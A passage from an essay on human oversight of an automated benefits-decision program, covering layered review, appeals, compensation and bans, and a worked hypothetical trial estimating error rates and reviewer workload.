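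The employer's letter could have no effect on the decision for several reasons. It may be missing from the file, or the screen may not show that it exists. The official may read it but misunderstand the rule on back pay, or she may understand the rule but lack permission to change the result. Training would help her understand the rule, but it wouldn't give her that permission.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. The first is real-time oversight by the official who reads individual claims. The second is systemic oversight by someone else, who watches for patterns across many claims and can have the program redesigned. The third is a compliance officer, who checks that the office follows the law. An official who kept seeing the same mistake about back pay could report it to the second layer.

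They turned this into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. Rules that simply add a second reviewer could create the same problem. Completing the template takes little more than meetings between people who know the task, the technology and the law. But the four trials tested whether it helped people think through their plans, not whether it reduced harm. An office could complete the template and still have reviewers who miss most of the errors. Gaube and colleagues list evaluating oversight and keeping reviewers' skills from fading among the unsolved problems.

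### Doing without case-by-case review

Crootof and colleagues concede that putting a human in the loop successfully may not be worth the effort, and that other measures may serve the same goals better. An audit could find that a program misreads back pay in thousands of claims, but probably too late to save the woman's home.

An explanation could help her sooner. If the refusal letter listed every payment the program had counted, she could see the mistake herself. Including the list takes little effort once the program can produce it, and experiments have found that giving reasons makes decisions seem fairer. But she would still need someone with the power to correct the result.

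An easy appeal would give her that, and a human would have to review only the claims people dispute. The office could include a short form with each refusal and keep paying existing claimants until it had decided the appeal. It would lose some money on appeals that failed, and people who did not understand the letter or had given up on the office would still be unprotected. Most people in the British survey said being able to appeal would make them more comfortable with AI, but that does not show how they would feel after an actual appeal.

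Crootof and colleagues suggest forcing companies to bear the costs of harmful technology. A legislature could likewise make the office compensate people with a fixed sum for each wrongful refusal, which would give managers a financial reason to find a better program. The incentive is weaker for a public agency because it pays with taxpayers' money, and compensation paid a year later does not undo an eviction.

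A ban is the right answer when the use of an algorithm is itself the problem. Several American jurisdictions have banned their police from using facial recognition or predictive policing, and Green argues that such systems would still be unjust if they were more accurate. That argument is harder to make about a program that adds up a claimant's income. Banning the program would return every claim to officials, who also make mistakes and treat similar people differently.

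### A trial at the benefits office

Suppose the program recommends 600 refusals a week. If reading a file properly takes 12 minutes, reviewing them all would take 120 hours a week, or four officials at 30 hours each. The office instead reviews only the 120 refusals whose files contain a document the program cannot read. That takes 24 hours a week, which two officials share. They spend the rest of their time deciding other claims without the program, to keep their skills.

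The other 480 refusals go out automatically, which in the European Union would normally require a law allowing it. Each letter truthfully states whether an official has read the file, lists the income the program counted, and includes an appeal form.

The office tries this for ten weeks. Examiners from outside the office recheck every override and a random sample of 400 automatic refusals, while planted claims measure how many errors the officials miss. Suppose the checks lead to these estimates:

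| | Refusals the program recommended | Wrong before review | Wrongful refusals sent | Wrongful payments added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewed** | 1,200 | 360 | 144 | 42 |
| **Automatic** | 4,800 | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| **Total** | 6,000 | 600 | 384 | 42 |

The officials did well, correcting 216 wrongful refusals and adding only 42 wrongful payments. But 384 of the 5,742 refusals that went out (6.7 percent) were still wrong. If the office had promised to stop the automatic refusals when more than 5 percent of all refusals were wrong, it would now have to stop them, even though its reviewers had passed their test. It would need to set that limit before seeing the results, preferably with a public vote, because afterward managers would be tempted to call 6.7 percent acceptable.

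At half an hour per claim, the examiners would need 329 hours for the 658 rechecks, more than the 240 hours the officials spent on the reviews themselves. To reduce that time, the office could use smaller samples once the system was stable and return to larger ones whenever the program or the staff changed.

The office should publish its error rates, how many decisions reviewers override, how long they typically spend on each file and the results of appeals, including differences between groups of claimants. Publishing this could reduce trust in the office, since participants in experiments lost confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes. But a claimant who learned that about one refusal in fifteen was wrong would have a good reason to check her letter and appeal.
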